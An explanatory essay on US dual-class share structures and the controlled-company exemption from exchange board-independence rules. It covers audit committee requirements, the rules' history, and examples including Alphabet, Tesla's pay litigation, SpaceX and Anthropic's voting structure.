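# Founder control, dual-class shares and the controlled-company exemption from board independence rules

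## Shares, votes and boards

A company that sells shares to the public usually attaches one vote to each share. Some founders keep shares that carry ten votes or more, which lets them sell most of the company and still choose its directors. US stock exchanges allow this. If one person or group holds more than half the votes, the exchanges also class the company as a controlled company and exempt it from the rule that most of its directors must be independent. Its audit committee, which oversees the accounts, must still consist entirely of independent directors. Founders hold more than half the votes at Meta and at SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, so the old question of who can check a controlling founder now partly concerns AI companies.

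### What shareholders decide and what directors do

A share is a claim on part of a company's profits, usually with a vote attached. Shareholders elect a board of directors rather than running the company themselves. The board hires and dismisses the chief executive, approves major decisions and oversees the rest. Directors owe fiduciary duties, which are legal obligations to act carefully and to put the interests of the company and its shareholders ahead of their own.

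Besides electing directors, shareholders vote on fairly few matters. Mergers, the sale of major assets, liquidation and many changes to the charter (the company's founding document) normally need their consent under state or federal law. The New York Stock Exchange also requires its listed companies to get shareholder approval for plans that pay staff in shares and for certain large issues of new stock, such as some that exceed 19.9% of the shares already outstanding (NYSE, 2026). A majority of the votes cast is enough for the approvals the exchange requires. The board and managers decide everything else, including what the company builds and how much risk it takes.

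The election of directors is the most important shareholder vote. In the United States, shareholders usually vote on each seat separately, so a holder of 51% of the votes can fill every seat on the board. The same majority can usually remove directors too.

Boards do much of their work in committees. The audit committee oversees financial reporting, hires and pays the outside auditor, and sets up a channel for complaints about the accounts. According to Practical Law's *Corporate Governance Standards* (2023), the NYSE and Nasdaq both require this committee to have at least three members, including at least one with a background in accounting or finance. The compensation committee sets top executives' pay, and the nominating committee proposes candidates for the board.

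Executives have a personal stake in the choice of auditor, their own pay and the choice of directors. A chief executive who picked the auditor, for example, would be choosing who checks the chief executive's own figures. This is the reason for requiring outside directors, who have no job at the company or other close ties to it. NYSE and Nasdaq have separate but similar tests of which ties disqualify a director from counting as independent.

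In 1932 Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means described companies with so many small shareholders that none had the power to supervise the managers, who then did as they liked. Independent directors supervise managers on behalf of these scattered owners. But a company with a controller, meaning someone able to elect a majority of the board, already has a shareholder with the power to supervise its managers. Tian (2026), in *SpaceX's supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play*, a commentary written with Jeffrey Sonnenfeld, argues that a controlling shareholder solves the problem Berle and Means described. This seems right when the managers are hired. But a controller who is also the chief executive protects the public shareholders (everyone except the controller and the controller's allies) less, because the directors are elected by the person those shareholders would want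 them to supervise.

### Who writes the rules

Rules about boards come from state corporate law, from federal law and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and from the stock exchanges. The exemption for controlled companies exists in only some of these sets of rules.

The law of the state where a company is incorporated governs its directors' duties and how its shareholders vote, whether the company is public or private. Federal law came later and concentrated on what a public company must disclose to investors and how it may ask for their votes. The SEC writes the detailed federal rules.

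Stock exchanges set listing standards, the conditions a company must meet to keep its shares trading there. One standard requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent. An exchange can delist the shares of a company that breaks the rules, but it cannot fine the directors or take the company to court as a government would. It must file changes to its rules with the SEC for approval. Exchanges also compete with each other for listings, which explains much of the history below.

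After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened financial reporting and put the audit committee in direct charge of the outside auditor. The Act also required the SEC to make the exchanges mandate fully independent audit committees, which the SEC did in 2003 through Rule 10A-3. The audit committee requirement therefore comes from federal law, while the requirement for a majority-independent board comes from the exchanges' own rules.

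### How a small stake becomes a majority

In a dual-class structure, some shares carry more votes than others. For example, in a company with 1,100 shares that all earn the same dividend, the founder might hold 100 Class B shares with ten votes each, and the public 1,000 Class A shares with one vote each. The founder and the public then have 1,000 votes each, although the founder owns only 9.1% of the company. With one more share, the founder could outvote all the other shareholders combined.

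The general version is short. If the founder owns a fraction *x* of all the shares, each with *k* votes, and all other shares have one vote, then

founder's share of the votes = *kx* / (*kx* + 1 − *x*)

and this passes one half as soon as *x* is larger than 1/(*k* + 1). With ten votes a share the threshold is 1/11. With twenty it falls to 1/21, or 4.8%. With one vote a share it is the ordinary one half.

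The gap between a controller's share of the votes and share of the company's economic value is the wedge. Here is how it moves with ten-vote shares if the founder gradually sells, on the usual arrangement that a ten-vote share becomes a one-vote share once someone outside the founder's circle buys it:

| Founder's share of the company | Founder's share of the votes | Wedge, in percentage points |
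|---|---|---|
| 51% | 91% | 40 |
| 42% | 88% | 46 |
| 25% | 77% | 52 |
| 9.1% | 50% | 41 |

Selling half the stake, from 51% to 25%, costs the founder very little control. The wedge is widest when the founder owns about 24%.

SpaceX's figures are close to those in the second row. *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* (Adams and Ferreira, 2026) reports that Elon Musk holds about 42% of the rights to the company's cash flow and more than 80% of its votes. The formula gives him 88% of the votes, which is a little high because a small group of other insiders also holds ten-vote shares.

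A charter can also give a share a fixed percentage of the total vote instead of a set number of votes. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the AI developer Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing provides for a single share, held by a company that its seven co-founders own, that carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters and no claim on profits.

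The wedge between voting power and ownership can strengthen a controller's incentive to benefit at public shareholders' expense. If a controller with 25% of a company has it overpay by $100 million for a business the controller owns, the controller gains $100 million and loses $25 million through the fall in the value of the shares. Public shareholders bear the other $75 million. At 9.1% ownership, the controller's loss falls to about $9 million. Economists call such gains private benefits of control, and they can also be non-monetary, such as a pet project or a secure job. The example doesn't show how often controllers act on this incentive, and a founder with a quarter of a very large company still has a great deal to lose from running it badly.

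### How the exchanges came to accept unequal votes

For about sixty years from the mid-1920s, NYSE refused to list any company whose classes of common stock had unequal votes and delisted companies that created such classes, according to its *Proposed Rules Changes* (1986). The American Stock Exchange (Amex) had weaker limits and Nasdaq had none, so a company that wanted unequal votes could list on one of them instead.

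In 1984 General Motors announced a second class of stock with half a vote per share. This broke the NYSE's rule against unequal votes, but the exchange did not delist the company, which was one of the largest in the country. A subcommittee then surveyed more than 3,200 of the exchange's constituents. Only 13% replied, and a large majority of them favored allowing two classes if shareholders approved. In September 1986 the exchange asked the SEC for permission to relax the rule. Under the proposal, a company that was already public could create unequal votes with the approval of a majority of its independent directors and a majority of the votes held by public shareholders. A company that had unequal votes when it went public would need no approval.

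NYSE told the SEC that it still believed in one share, one vote, but that competition might well prevent it from keeping the policy if other exchanges did not. It also pointed to changes since the 1920s that made the old rule less necessary, including that every domestic company on the exchange now had an audit committee of independent directors. From the beginning, then, the case for tolerating unequal votes rested partly on independent audit committees, even though a controlling shareholder can elect their members.

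The SEC wrote its own rule instead of approving the request. Rule 19c-4, of July 1988, barred the exchanges from listing a company that took any step to cut its existing shareholders' voting rights, even if those shareholders had approved the change. The Commission overrode such votes because of a collective action problem. A holder of a few hundred shares has little reason to study a complicated proposal, since one small vote will hardly change the result, so a properly run ballot can still hurt the people voting. The rule still allowed companies to go public with unequal voting rights.

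The Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, challenged the rule, and a federal appeals court in Washington struck it down in June 1990. The SEC could amend exchange rules to further the purposes of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. Judge Williams (1990), in *The Business Roundtable, Petitioner, v. Securities and Exchange Commission, Respondent*, held that for shareholder votes those purposes covered disclosure and perhaps procedure. The allocation of votes was a matter of substance, which Congress had left to the states. The court also found no limit to the SEC's argument. If the Commission could allocate votes in this way, it could also require independent directors and audit committees, and it would end up writing a federal corporate law by controlling access to the stock market. The judges took no view on whether the rule was wise. Their reasoning helps explain why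 the later federal rule on audit committees rested on an Act of Congress.

The exchanges could still adopt what the SEC could not impose. Encouraged by the SEC's chairman, Arthur Levitt, the NYSE, Amex and Nasdaq's parent body agreed on a common policy, and the SEC's *Order Granting Approval to Rule Changes* (1994) put it into force that December. Under the policy, a listed company may not reduce or restrict the votes of its existing public shareholders, for example by creating a new class of shares with more votes than theirs. A company may still go public with two classes and issue more of the high-vote shares afterwards. The SEC reasoned that an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public, takes votes from no one because there are no public shareholders yet, and that those who buy later know what they are buying.

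One pension fund, the Houston Firemen's Relief and Retirement Fund, objected. It wanted a ceiling of ten votes to one and an exclusive right for low-vote shareholders to elect at least a quarter of the board. The SEC replied that the law did not require such safeguards and that investors in a dual-class company accept its structure when they buy. The second point is fair but incomplete. A buyer at the IPO can read how many votes each share carries but cannot know how much of the company the founder will still own in ten years, and the wedge between the founder's voting power and economic stake depends on both. If the SEC had insisted on the board seats the fund proposed, public shareholders in every new dual-class company would have had a few directors who did not owe their positions to the controller.

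The voting rights policy is still largely in force. NYSE reminded companies in January 2026 that a shareholder vote does not cure a breach. According to Securities Law Blog's *Nasdaq And NYSE MKT Voting Rights Rules* (2019), the guidance to the exchanges' rules expressly allows a company to list with a class of high-vote stock.

### How common dual-class companies are

The standard count of companies that go public with more than one class of shares comes from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida. Ritter (2026), in *Initial Public Offerings*, found two or more classes at 37 of the 90 operating companies that went public in the United States in 2025, or 41%, compared with an average of 10% from 1980 through 2024. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in 2025, 15 had two or more classes.

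The 2025 figure comes from a small sample of 90 IPOs, and the year was unusual. The dual-class share of IPOs had been 22% in 2024, and most of the jump came from outside technology, where the share rose from 17% to 37%. The trend in technology is older and steadier. Ritter counts 324 dual-class technology IPOs since 1980. Exactly half took place in 2015 or later, although those years had only about an eighth of all technology IPOs since 1980.

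Adams and Ferreira use a narrower sample and get a somewhat lower figure for 2025, about 35%. By market value, however, dual-class companies made up close to 95% of that year's technology IPOs in their data, because the largest companies are the most likely to have the structure.

These figures are for newly listed companies. The structure is much rarer among all listed companies. Railpen's *Undermining the shareholder voice* (2023), a report from a coalition of investors, cites a 2019 figure of 7% for the Russell 3000, a broad index of US companies. The percentage has probably risen since.

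A founder is not always in charge of a dual-class company. In Adams and Ferreira's sample, 47% of dual-class companies had a founder as chief executive when they went public, compared with 38% of the others. Sometimes the controller is another company. When the chipmaker Intel floated its subsidiary Mobileye in 2022, it kept all the ten-vote shares, which gave it roughly 99% of the votes.

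## When a company counts as controlled

NYSE and Nasdaq both define a controlled company as one in which an individual, a group or another company holds more than 50% of the voting power for the election of directors, according to a summary by the law firm Weil (2026). Mark Zuckerberg holds that majority at Meta, and Intel does at Mobileye. Groups are harder to identify, and some people dominate a company with far less than half its votes.

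### More than half of which votes?

A shareholder with exactly half the votes does not meet the threshold. The exchanges measure a shareholder's votes as a share of all votes, including those not cast. Many shareholders don't vote, so someone with well under half the votes can often win an election. For example, a shareholder with 42% of the votes would still win if 70% of the other votes were cast and all of them went against that shareholder. The company would still need a majority-independent board.

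Economic ownership doesn't affect whether a company counts as controlled. An investor who owned 60% of a company through non-voting shares would not make it controlled, but a single share with 50.1% of the votes for directors could, even if it carried no claim on profits. Counting only votes makes sense for an exemption from board independence rules, because votes decide who sits on the board. But it groups very different companies together, from a subsidiary whose parent owns 90% of it to a company whose founder owns 10% but holds most of the votes.

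The phrase "for the election of directors" was added later. According to FindLaw's *SEC Approves NYSE and NASDAQ Proposals Relating to Director Independence*, the definition the SEC approved in November 2003 referred only to more than 50% of the voting power. The added words matter when shares carry different votes on different questions. For example, if an investor can block a merger but has no say over directors, that investor's votes don't count toward the 50%.

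A company can also lose controlled status, for instance when a founder sells shares. According to Weil, it needs at least one independent director on each of its pay and nominating committees from that day, and an independent majority on each within 90 days. Within a year, both committees must be fully independent and the board must have an independent majority.

### Shareholders who act as a group

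If two shareholders each hold 30% of the votes, they have a majority between them, but the company is controlled only if they form a group. The concept of a group comes from federal securities law, which treats shareholders who agree to act together in buying, holding, voting or selling a company's shares as one holder and requires them to report their combined stake publicly once it passes 5%. Staff guidance from the SEC (2025) gives the example of a limited partnership and two general partners who together held more than 5% of a company, with the purpose or effect of influencing its control, and reported their shares as a group.

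Under Nasdaq's guidance on the exemption, shareholders count as a group only if they have publicly filed a notice that they are acting as one, for example on Schedule 13D, the form for large holders who may seek to influence a company. Such groups are often based on a written agreement in which founders or early investors promise to vote the same way.

Requiring a filing stops a company from claiming the exemption just because some friendly shareholders together hold more than half the votes. It also makes the status partly a matter of choice, because those shareholders can make the company a controlled one by signing an agreement and disclosing it, without any change in their holdings.

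### Alphabet's two founders

Alphabet, Google's parent, shows how much can depend on the group element. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, own most of its Class B shares, which have ten votes each, compared with one for Class A shares and none for Class C. Based on the share counts in Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026), Class B makes up about 7% of the company's shares but carries 59% of the votes.

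Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* lists Page with 27.4% of the votes and Brin with 25.3% as of April 2026. Neither has a majority alone, but together they have 52.7%, so Alphabet is a controlled company only if the two count as a group.

Alphabet does not claim controlled-company status in its proxy statement's description of the board. A company that relies on the exemption must disclose it, and the board Alphabet reports meets the independence rules without it. Seven of the ten directors are independent under Nasdaq's test, and only independent directors sit on the audit, risk, pay and nominating committees. The one other standing committee consists of Page, Brin and the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and it did not meet in 2025. Alphabet doesn't explain its status. The likely reason it doesn't claim to be controlled is that the founders have not declared themselves a group. The ownership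 table lists their holdings separately, and its notes mention no agreement to vote together.

In practice, Page and Brin can elect or remove every director whenever they agree. They could also defeat a 2026 shareholder proposal for equal voting rights, which the board opposed. If they disagree, the shareholders with the other 47% of the votes decide the outcome. A binding agreement between the founders would take that role away from the other shareholders, so a group differs from two founders who usually agree, although the difference probably matters little in an ordinary year.

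The founders' joint majority is also narrow. Class B shares lose their extra votes when sold. Based on the April figures, Page and Brin would drop below half of the votes if they sold about 71 million of their 748 million shares. After that, even a signed agreement between them would not make Alphabet a controlled company.

### Control in Delaware law

Delaware, where many large US companies incorporate, has its own concept of a controlling stockholder. Someone with more than half the votes qualifies, and someone with fewer can qualify if they dominate the company's affairs or the particular decision in dispute. Judges decide this afterwards, in a lawsuit, by looking at the person's stake, position and ties to the directors, and at how the decision was made.

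Whether a shareholder controls the company can decide a lawsuit over a transaction. Judges normally defer to a board's business decisions, including what to pay the chief executive. But if a controlling shareholder had a personal interest in the transaction, judges usually apply the "entire fairness" standard, which requires the defendants to prove that both the process and the price were fair. The defendants can shift the burden of proof to the plaintiff if a majority of the other shareholders approved the transaction after receiving full information.

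Control exempts a company from some exchange rules but exposes its decisions to closer review in a Delaware court. A fixed percentage suits the exchanges because companies apply the exemption themselves, with no judge to examine the facts. Delaware's approach can catch domination that a vote count misses, but before 2025 a shareholder with 20% of the votes could not easily know in advance whether a court would treat them as a controller. A Delaware statute narrowed the concept that year, and a shareholder without a majority must now have at least one-third of the votes to count as a controller.

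### Elon Musk's pay at Tesla

Tesla has one vote per share, and Musk owned 21.9% of it when its board approved his pay plan in 2018. A stake of that size could win a board election against united opposition only if fewer than 28% of the other votes were cast. Tesla was far from being a controlled company, and Nasdaq's rules on independent directors applied to it in full.

Shareholders sued over Tesla's 2016 purchase of SolarCity, a solar energy company that Musk chaired, and argued that he controlled Tesla. In 2018 Vice Chancellor Slights let the case, *In re Tesla Motors, Inc. Stockholder Litigation*, go ahead. At that stage the plaintiffs only had to show that control was reasonably conceivable. As the National Law Review reports, they pointed to Musk's roles as chief executive, chairman and visionary, his strong connections with board members, and his public description of Tesla as his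 company. Later rulings in the case did not settle whether he controlled Tesla.

Tesla's 2018 pay plan offered Elon Musk stock options worth up to $55.8 billion, about 250 times the median plan at comparable companies. Richard Tornetta, a shareholder, sued. After a five-day trial, Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick ruled for Tornetta in *Richard J. Tornetta v. Elon Musk et al* (2024) and wrote, "At least as to this transaction, Musk controlled Tesla."

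She relied on more than Musk's 21.9% stake. Musk was chief executive, chairman and effectively a founder, and he had close ties to the people who were supposed to negotiate with him. The chair of the compensation committee had known him for 15 years. Another member had done business with him for more than 20 and regularly vacationed with his family. Tesla's general counsel, a main go-between, had been his divorce lawyer. Musk proposed the size and structure of the award, and the only major change came when he lowered his own request six months later. He also changed the timetable or the terms just before six of the directors' ten meetings on the plan. The committee chair testified that he and Musk "were not on different sides of things."

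Musk could not have elected these directors alone, and the other shareholders had approved the plan. McCormick gave that vote little weight because Tesla's proxy statement had wrongly described key directors as independent and had left out details of the process. She found the plan unfair and ordered it rescinded, so Musk would lose the options.

Tesla then put the same award to a second vote and sent shareholders a copy of McCormick's opinion. A majority of the disinterested shares backed the award in June 2024, according to Katten's *Delaware Corporate Law at an Inflection Point*. This vote is better evidence that investors wanted the plan. McCormick still refused to change her judgment, holding that Tesla could not raise ratification as a defense after trial and that the new proxy statement was also misleading.

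On December 19, 2025, the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously restored Musk's pay. Mondaq's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Total Rescission of Musk Pay* explains that rescission has to return everyone to their starting position, which was impossible because Musk had already done the work. The court awarded Tesla nominal damages of $1. It did not decide whether Musk had controlled the transaction, as Paul, Weiss' *Delaware Supreme Court Restores Musk's Tesla Compensation* points out. The justices wrote only that they had "varying views on the liability determination" (quoted in O'Connell, 2025, *Current Month (December 2025)*).

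The higher court thus neither endorsed nor overturned McCormick's finding of control, so it did not clear Musk of controlling Tesla. Tesla had no exemption, and its compensation committee was made up of outside directors, yet McCormick found that they did not really negotiate with Musk. Her findings suggest that the exchanges' 50% test may understate the influence a chief executive with a fifth of the votes has over a board.

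### When two bodies elect different directors

The exchanges' definition is simplest to apply when all voting shares elect the whole board together. It is harder to apply when some share classes elect their own directors, as they do at both SpaceX and Anthropic. Suppose a company has seven directors, and a trust owns a special class of shares that alone elects four of them. The other shares elect the remaining three. A separate company owned by the founders holds 50.1% of the votes for those three seats, and the public holds 49.9%.

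Who holds more than 50% of the voting power for the election of directors? The definition has no rule for combining separate elections, and the answer depends on how one counts:

| What one counts | Trust | Founders' company | Public | Who is over the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seats each can fill | 4 of 7 | 3 of 7 | None | Trust |
| Votes, weighted by seats | 57.1% | 21.5% | 21.4% | Trust |
| Votes for the three general seats only | None | 50.1% | 49.9% | Founders' company |
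| A majority in every election | Fails for 3 seats | Fails for 4 seats | Fails for all 7 | Nobody |

Each weighted figure is a holder's share of the votes for certain seats multiplied by the fraction of the board those seats represent. The founders' company has 50.1% of the votes for three-sevenths of the board, so its weighted figure is 21.5%.

The founders' company crosses the threshold only if one treats the trust's rights as a power of appointment and leaves them out of the count. That is hard to reconcile with the wording, since the trust elects its directors by voting shares. The last reading is also strained, because it implies that no one controls a company even though the trust can choose most of its board.

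Counting seats and weighting votes give the same answer here, but in other cases they can differ. If the trust elected three directors and the founders' company held 50.1% of the votes for the other four, the founders' company could fill four of the seven seats. Its weighted share would be 28.6%, against 42.9% for the trust, and nobody would pass 50%. Counting seats seems the better method, because a holder with 50.1% of the votes for a seat always wins it.

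In the original example, the company is controlled under all three of the first readings, which disagree only about who controls it. That disagreement matters a great deal for an audit committee. If its members come from the four directors elected by the trust, the founders' company cannot vote them off the board, but the trust can decline to re-elect them. If the founders ran the business and the trust had always elected whomever they suggested, a Delaware judge could find that the founders controlled a particular transaction, regardless of how many directors each side elected.

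## What the exemption lifts and what it leaves in force

A controlled company may skip three of the exchanges' requirements: a majority-independent board, an independent compensation committee and an independent nominating committee. Under Section 303A of the NYSE's Listed Company Manual (NYSE, 2026), a company can use "any or all" of the three exemptions, so a founder could keep an independent compensation committee and still fill most of the board with colleagues. Nasdaq's version is in Rule 5615(a)(7), which older documents cite as Rule 5615(c), and in a guidance note, IM-5615-5.

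### The requirements a controlled company can skip

The two committee requirements cover duties and procedures as well as membership. On the NYSE, according to Weil, the compensation committee must have a written charter, set the chief executive's goals and evaluate performance against them. Only the committee may hire pay consultants, and it must first consider six factors that bear on their independence from management. On Nasdaq, the chief executive may not be present while the committee discusses or votes on the chief executive's pay. Nasdaq also accepts a vote of the independent directors in place of a nominating committee.

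A controlled company is exempt from all of these requirements. It needs neither committee, and if it has them, the founder can chair both. Nasdaq's rules also allow a founder who is chief executive to take part in the board's vote on the founder's own pay. State law still applies, and in Delaware a shareholder could challenge the award in court.

A company that uses the exemption must disclose it. The law firm Perkins Coie's *Public Company Handbook* tells companies to describe their controlled status in their SEC filings and state that they rely on the exemption. The NYSE used to have its own disclosure requirement, but in 2010 it switched to the federal disclosure rules (SEC, 2009), so a company that omits the information now breaks an SEC rule as well as a listing standard. A controlled company on Nasdaq that doesn't use the exemption needs no special disclosure. Investors therefore can't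 assume that a company has no controller just because its description of the board doesn't mention one.

### Who can sit on the audit committee

The exemption does not cover the audit committee. Under SEC Rule 10A-3, every member of the committee must be a director and may not take certain fees or be an affiliate of the company (eCFR, *Listing standards relating to audit committees*). The SEC's *Standards Relating to Listed Company Audit Committees*, the release that adopted the rule, directed the exchanges not to list any company that fails to comply.

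The ban on fees covers any consulting, advisory or other compensatory fee, however small, from the company or its subsidiaries, apart from pay for serving as a director. It also covers fees received by a member's spouse, minor children or children living at home, and fees for legal, accounting, consulting, banking or financial advice from a firm in which the member is a partner or executive. A member may draw a fixed pension for past work, as long as it doesn't depend on future service.

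The exchanges' general test of independence is looser about money than Rule 10A-3. Payments from the company, other than director's fees, automatically disqualify a director only if they exceed $120,000 in any twelve-month period within the past three years. A director with a $50,000 consulting contract could not join the audit committee, but could count toward an independent majority if the rest of the board found that the contract did not compromise the director's independence. The general test also excludes anyone the company employed in the past three years, whereas Rule 10A-3 covers only current ties. Audit committee members must pass both tests.

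An affiliate is someone who controls the company, is under its control, or shares a controller with it. Control means the power to direct a company's management and policies, through votes, a contract or some other means. A founder with most of the votes is therefore an affiliate and cannot sit on the audit committee. If another company has control, its executives and any of its directors who are also its employees are affiliates too. So are the managing partners of an investment fund that has control.

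Because this definition of control is vague, the rule includes a safe harbor. A person who owns no more than 10% of any class of the company's voting shares and is not an executive officer does not count as controlling it. Someone who owns more than 10% is not automatically an affiliate, but the company has to judge from the facts whether they are one.

Because the safe harbor test applies to "any class" of voting shares, a director of a dual-class company can fall outside it while owning only a small part of the company. In the earlier example of a company with 100 ten-vote Class B shares and 1,000 one-vote Class A shares, a director with 11 Class B shares would own 1% of the company and have 5.5% of the votes, but would fall outside the safe harbor because those shares are 11% of Class B.

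Another exception covers people who sit on the boards of both a company and its affiliate. For instance, an outside director of Intel could serve on the audit committee of Mobileye, which Intel controls, if the director received only ordinary director's pay from each company and otherwise passed the federal independence test at both.

### What the audit committee decides

Under Rule 10A-3, the audit committee hires and pays the outside auditor, oversees its work and decides whether to keep it. The auditor reports directly to the committee, which also resolves disagreements between the auditor and management about the accounts. The committee's complaints channel must let employees raise concerns confidentially and anonymously.

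The committee can also hire its own lawyers and other advisers. The company must pay for them, for the auditor and for the committee's administrative expenses, and the committee decides how much is appropriate. This right to funding may be as important as any of its other powers, because without it a committee that wanted to investigate the chief executive might have to ask the chief executive for the money.

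These powers divide responsibility between the committee and management and don't take decisions away from shareholders. Under the rule's instructions, shareholders may still vote to approve or ratify the choice of auditor where a company's charter or governing law provides for it, but the committee must make any recommendation. At a controlled company, the controller decides that vote, though this rarely matters in practice because such votes are usually advisory in the United States.

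The exchanges add duties of their own. On the NYSE, the audit committee must help the board oversee the company's compliance with the law and must discuss the company's policies on assessing and managing risk. The NYSE also requires an internal audit function, meaning staff or contractors who check risk management and internal controls, and the committee oversees it. Nasdaq does not require an internal audit function.

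No exchange rule requires a company, controlled or not, to have a board committee on product safety. Federal law does require large listed banks to have a risk committee with an independent chair, so there is a precedent for requiring companies in one industry to have a board committee on a particular danger.

### Meetings without management

Controlled companies must also hold executive sessions, meetings of directors without management present. Cooley's *Comparison of Nasdaq and NYSE Corporate Governance Requirements*, a guide from another law firm, shows that the exchanges differ on who attends. Nasdaq requires the independent directors to meet alone regularly, at least twice a year. The NYSE requires regular meetings of all directors who are not executives. If any of those directors fail its independence test, the independent directors must also meet alone at least once a year.

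The difference can matter when the controller is not an executive. On the NYSE, a controlling shareholder who sits on the board but has no job at the company can attend the regular sessions without counting as independent. On Nasdaq, that shareholder can attend only if the board finds him or her independent, which is possible because neither exchange disqualifies a director for owning shares alone. On both exchanges, independent directors can use the sessions to talk without managers present, but the sessions have no power to decide anything.

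### Deals between the company and its insiders

The exchanges' rules on related-party transactions apply to those that a company must disclose under Item 404 of the SEC's Regulation S-K. These are broadly transactions above $120,000 in which a director, an executive, a holder of more than 5% of a class of voting shares or a close relative of any of them has a material interest.

On the NYSE, the audit committee or another independent body of the board must review such a transaction beforehand and prohibit it if they find it inconsistent with the interests of the company and its shareholders. In the earlier example of a company that overpays its controller by $100 million for a business, the directors reviewing the purchase would have to stop it if they recognized the overpayment, even if the controller held 80% of the votes. Nasdaq's rule is weaker as written. It requires "appropriate review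 and oversight" on an ongoing basis but does not expressly require anyone to review a deal in advance or block a bad one.

The founder's salary and share awards mostly fall outside this review, because Item 404 generally leaves out executive pay that the company reports under the separate rules on compensation. This matters little at an ordinary listed company, where an independent compensation committee handles executive pay. A controlled company can do without that committee, so the exchanges' rules may not require any independent director to approve what could be the company's largest transfer of value to its founder. If the award includes new shares, shareholders normally have to approve the plan, but the founder can vote too.

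### How long companies have to comply

A company going public has up to a year to make its audit committee fully independent. Rule 10A-3 (eCFR) exempts all but one of the members from the independence requirements for the first 90 days, and a minority of them for the first year. Both periods start when the company's registration statement, which it files with the SEC to sell its shares, takes effect. Cooley notes that this is typically the day before trading begins.

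A company can also begin trading with a one-person audit committee. Both exchanges require one member at listing, two within 90 days and three within a year. Nasdaq added this schedule in rule changes covered by a 2024 SEC order. After 90 days, a majority of the committee must be independent, so it needs at least two independent members.

Controlled companies get the same grace period. A company that puts non-independent directors on the committee during this time must disclose that it has done so and assess whether their presence would materially harm the committee's ability to act independently. A company that already had to file regular reports with the SEC before listing, for example because it had sold bonds to the public, cannot have any non-independent members on the committee.

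A company that stops being controlled has up to a year to meet the independence rules for its board and its pay and nominating committees. It gets no extra time for the audit committee, since the exemption never covered it. On the NYSE, it must also publish charters for the pay and nominating committees by the day its status changes.

The rules also allow time to correct some problems with audit committee membership. A member who loses independence for reasons outside their reasonable control can stay on the committee until the next annual meeting or for one year, whichever comes first. Nasdaq gives a company at least 180 days to fill a single vacancy that leaves the committee with fewer than three members.

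### An eight-member board with two independent directors

Suppose a founder holds 60% of the votes at a company that listed more than a year ago. The board has eight members, and two of them pass both the exchange's general test and Rule 10A-3. The table shows how the company would stand with and without the exemption.

| Requirement | NYSE section / Nasdaq rule | Without the exemption | With the exemption |
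|---|---|---|---|
| Majority-independent board | 303A.01 / 5605(b)(1) | Fails: needs five, has two | Lifted |
| Independent compensation committee | 303A.05 / 5605(d) | Passes if only the two serve | Lifted |
| Independent nominating committee | 303A.04 / 5605(e) | Passes if only the two serve | Lifted |
| Independent audit committee | 303A.06–07 / 5605(c) | Fails: needs three, has two | Still fails |
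| Meetings without management | 303A.03 / 5605(b)(2) | Passes if the two meet alone | Same |
| Related-party review | 314 / 5630 | Passes if the two do it | Same |

The exemption makes this board's problem much easier to fix, but the board still doesn't comply. Without the exemption, the company would have to replace three of its non-independent directors with independent ones, or add five independent directors to reach seven out of thirteen. With it, the company only has to replace one or add one. The three independent directors could then run the audit committee, but the other five or six could outvote them on anything the full board decides.

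If the same company had gone public six months ago and had not filed reports with the SEC before then, its board could comply without the exemption. Two independent directors are enough to meet the 90-day deadlines for all three committees, and the deadline for a majority-independent board would still be six months away.

Unlike the NYSE, Nasdaq also lets a director who meets Rule 10A-3's criteria but fails its general independence test join the audit committee for up to two years in "exceptional and limited circumstances." The director can't currently be an officer or employee, or a relative of an officer, and the company must disclose the relationship and explain the appointment.

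The penalty for a noncompliant audit committee depends on which rule it breaks. A committee of two independent directors breaks the exchanges' rule on size but not Rule 10A-3, which sets no minimum. The NYSE could issue a public reprimand, suspend the shares or delist them. If the founder filled the third seat with a paid adviser to the company, that would violate Rule 10A-3, and the NYSE would have to delist the company unless it fixed the problem in the time allowed. Public shareholders would then lose the main market for their shares, while the founder would keep control.

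## Why controlled companies were exempted

After Enron collapsed, the SEC's chairman, Harvey Pitt, asked the exchanges in February 2002 to review their governance standards. At the time, the NYSE required only three independent directors, enough to fill an audit committee. The exchange appointed a review committee, which heard 17 witnesses and recommended that independent directors make up a majority of every listed company's board, with no exception for companies with a controlling shareholder. Companies objected, and the exchange added an exception within two months.

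### From the committee's report to the SEC's order

The committee published its recommendations that June in NYSE's *New York Stock Exchange Corporate Accountability and Listing Standards Committee* (2002). It expected an independent majority to improve oversight and reduce the risk of damaging conflicts of interest. It was wary of large shareholders as well as managers. Under its proposal, a director who held 20% or more of the stock could sit on the audit committee but not vote or chair it, because a large shareholder's interests may differ from those of other shareholders. The NYSE committee also wrote that owning less than a controlling stake would not by itself rule out independence, which suggests that owning a controlling stake might.

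The NYSE received more than 300 comment letters and summarized them in *Corporate Governance Rule Proposals* (2002), which it filed with the SEC in August. More than half of the companies that commented said requiring a majority of independent directors would cause severe problems for controlled companies. They called the rule unfair to majority holders, who would lose rights that came with their shares. They also thought it unnecessary, because independent committees and better disclosure would protect minority shareholders. They warned that parent companies would float fewer subsidiaries, some listed companies would go private, and buyout and venture capital funds would be less willing to take their companies public.

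Most of these arguments concern parents and subsidiaries, but some companies whose own officers and directors held most of the stock also asked for an exemption. One of them argued that an independent compensation committee would be enough to protect outside shareholders. Family-owned companies complained that the rule would limit the family's role on the board. The NYSE therefore knew that some of the majority owners it was about to exempt also ran their companies.

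The NYSE went further and exempted controlled companies from the requirements for independent pay and nominating committees as well as for an independent majority. This removed two of the safeguards that companies had said made an independent majority unnecessary. Not every company wanted those safeguards. The parent of one listed subsidiary hoped to put its own executives on the subsidiary's compensation committee. The NYSE explained only that the exemption was meant to address the companies' concerns and would affect a small percentage of its listings.

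In the same filing, the exchange wrote that "the concern is independence from management," so owning even a significant amount of stock would not by itself disqualify a director. It also left out the committee's 20% limit on audit committee voting, because Congress had just passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which set its own rules for audit committees.

Nasdaq proposed a similar exemption. In October 2003 it added a condition that a controlled company's independent directors must still meet on their own.

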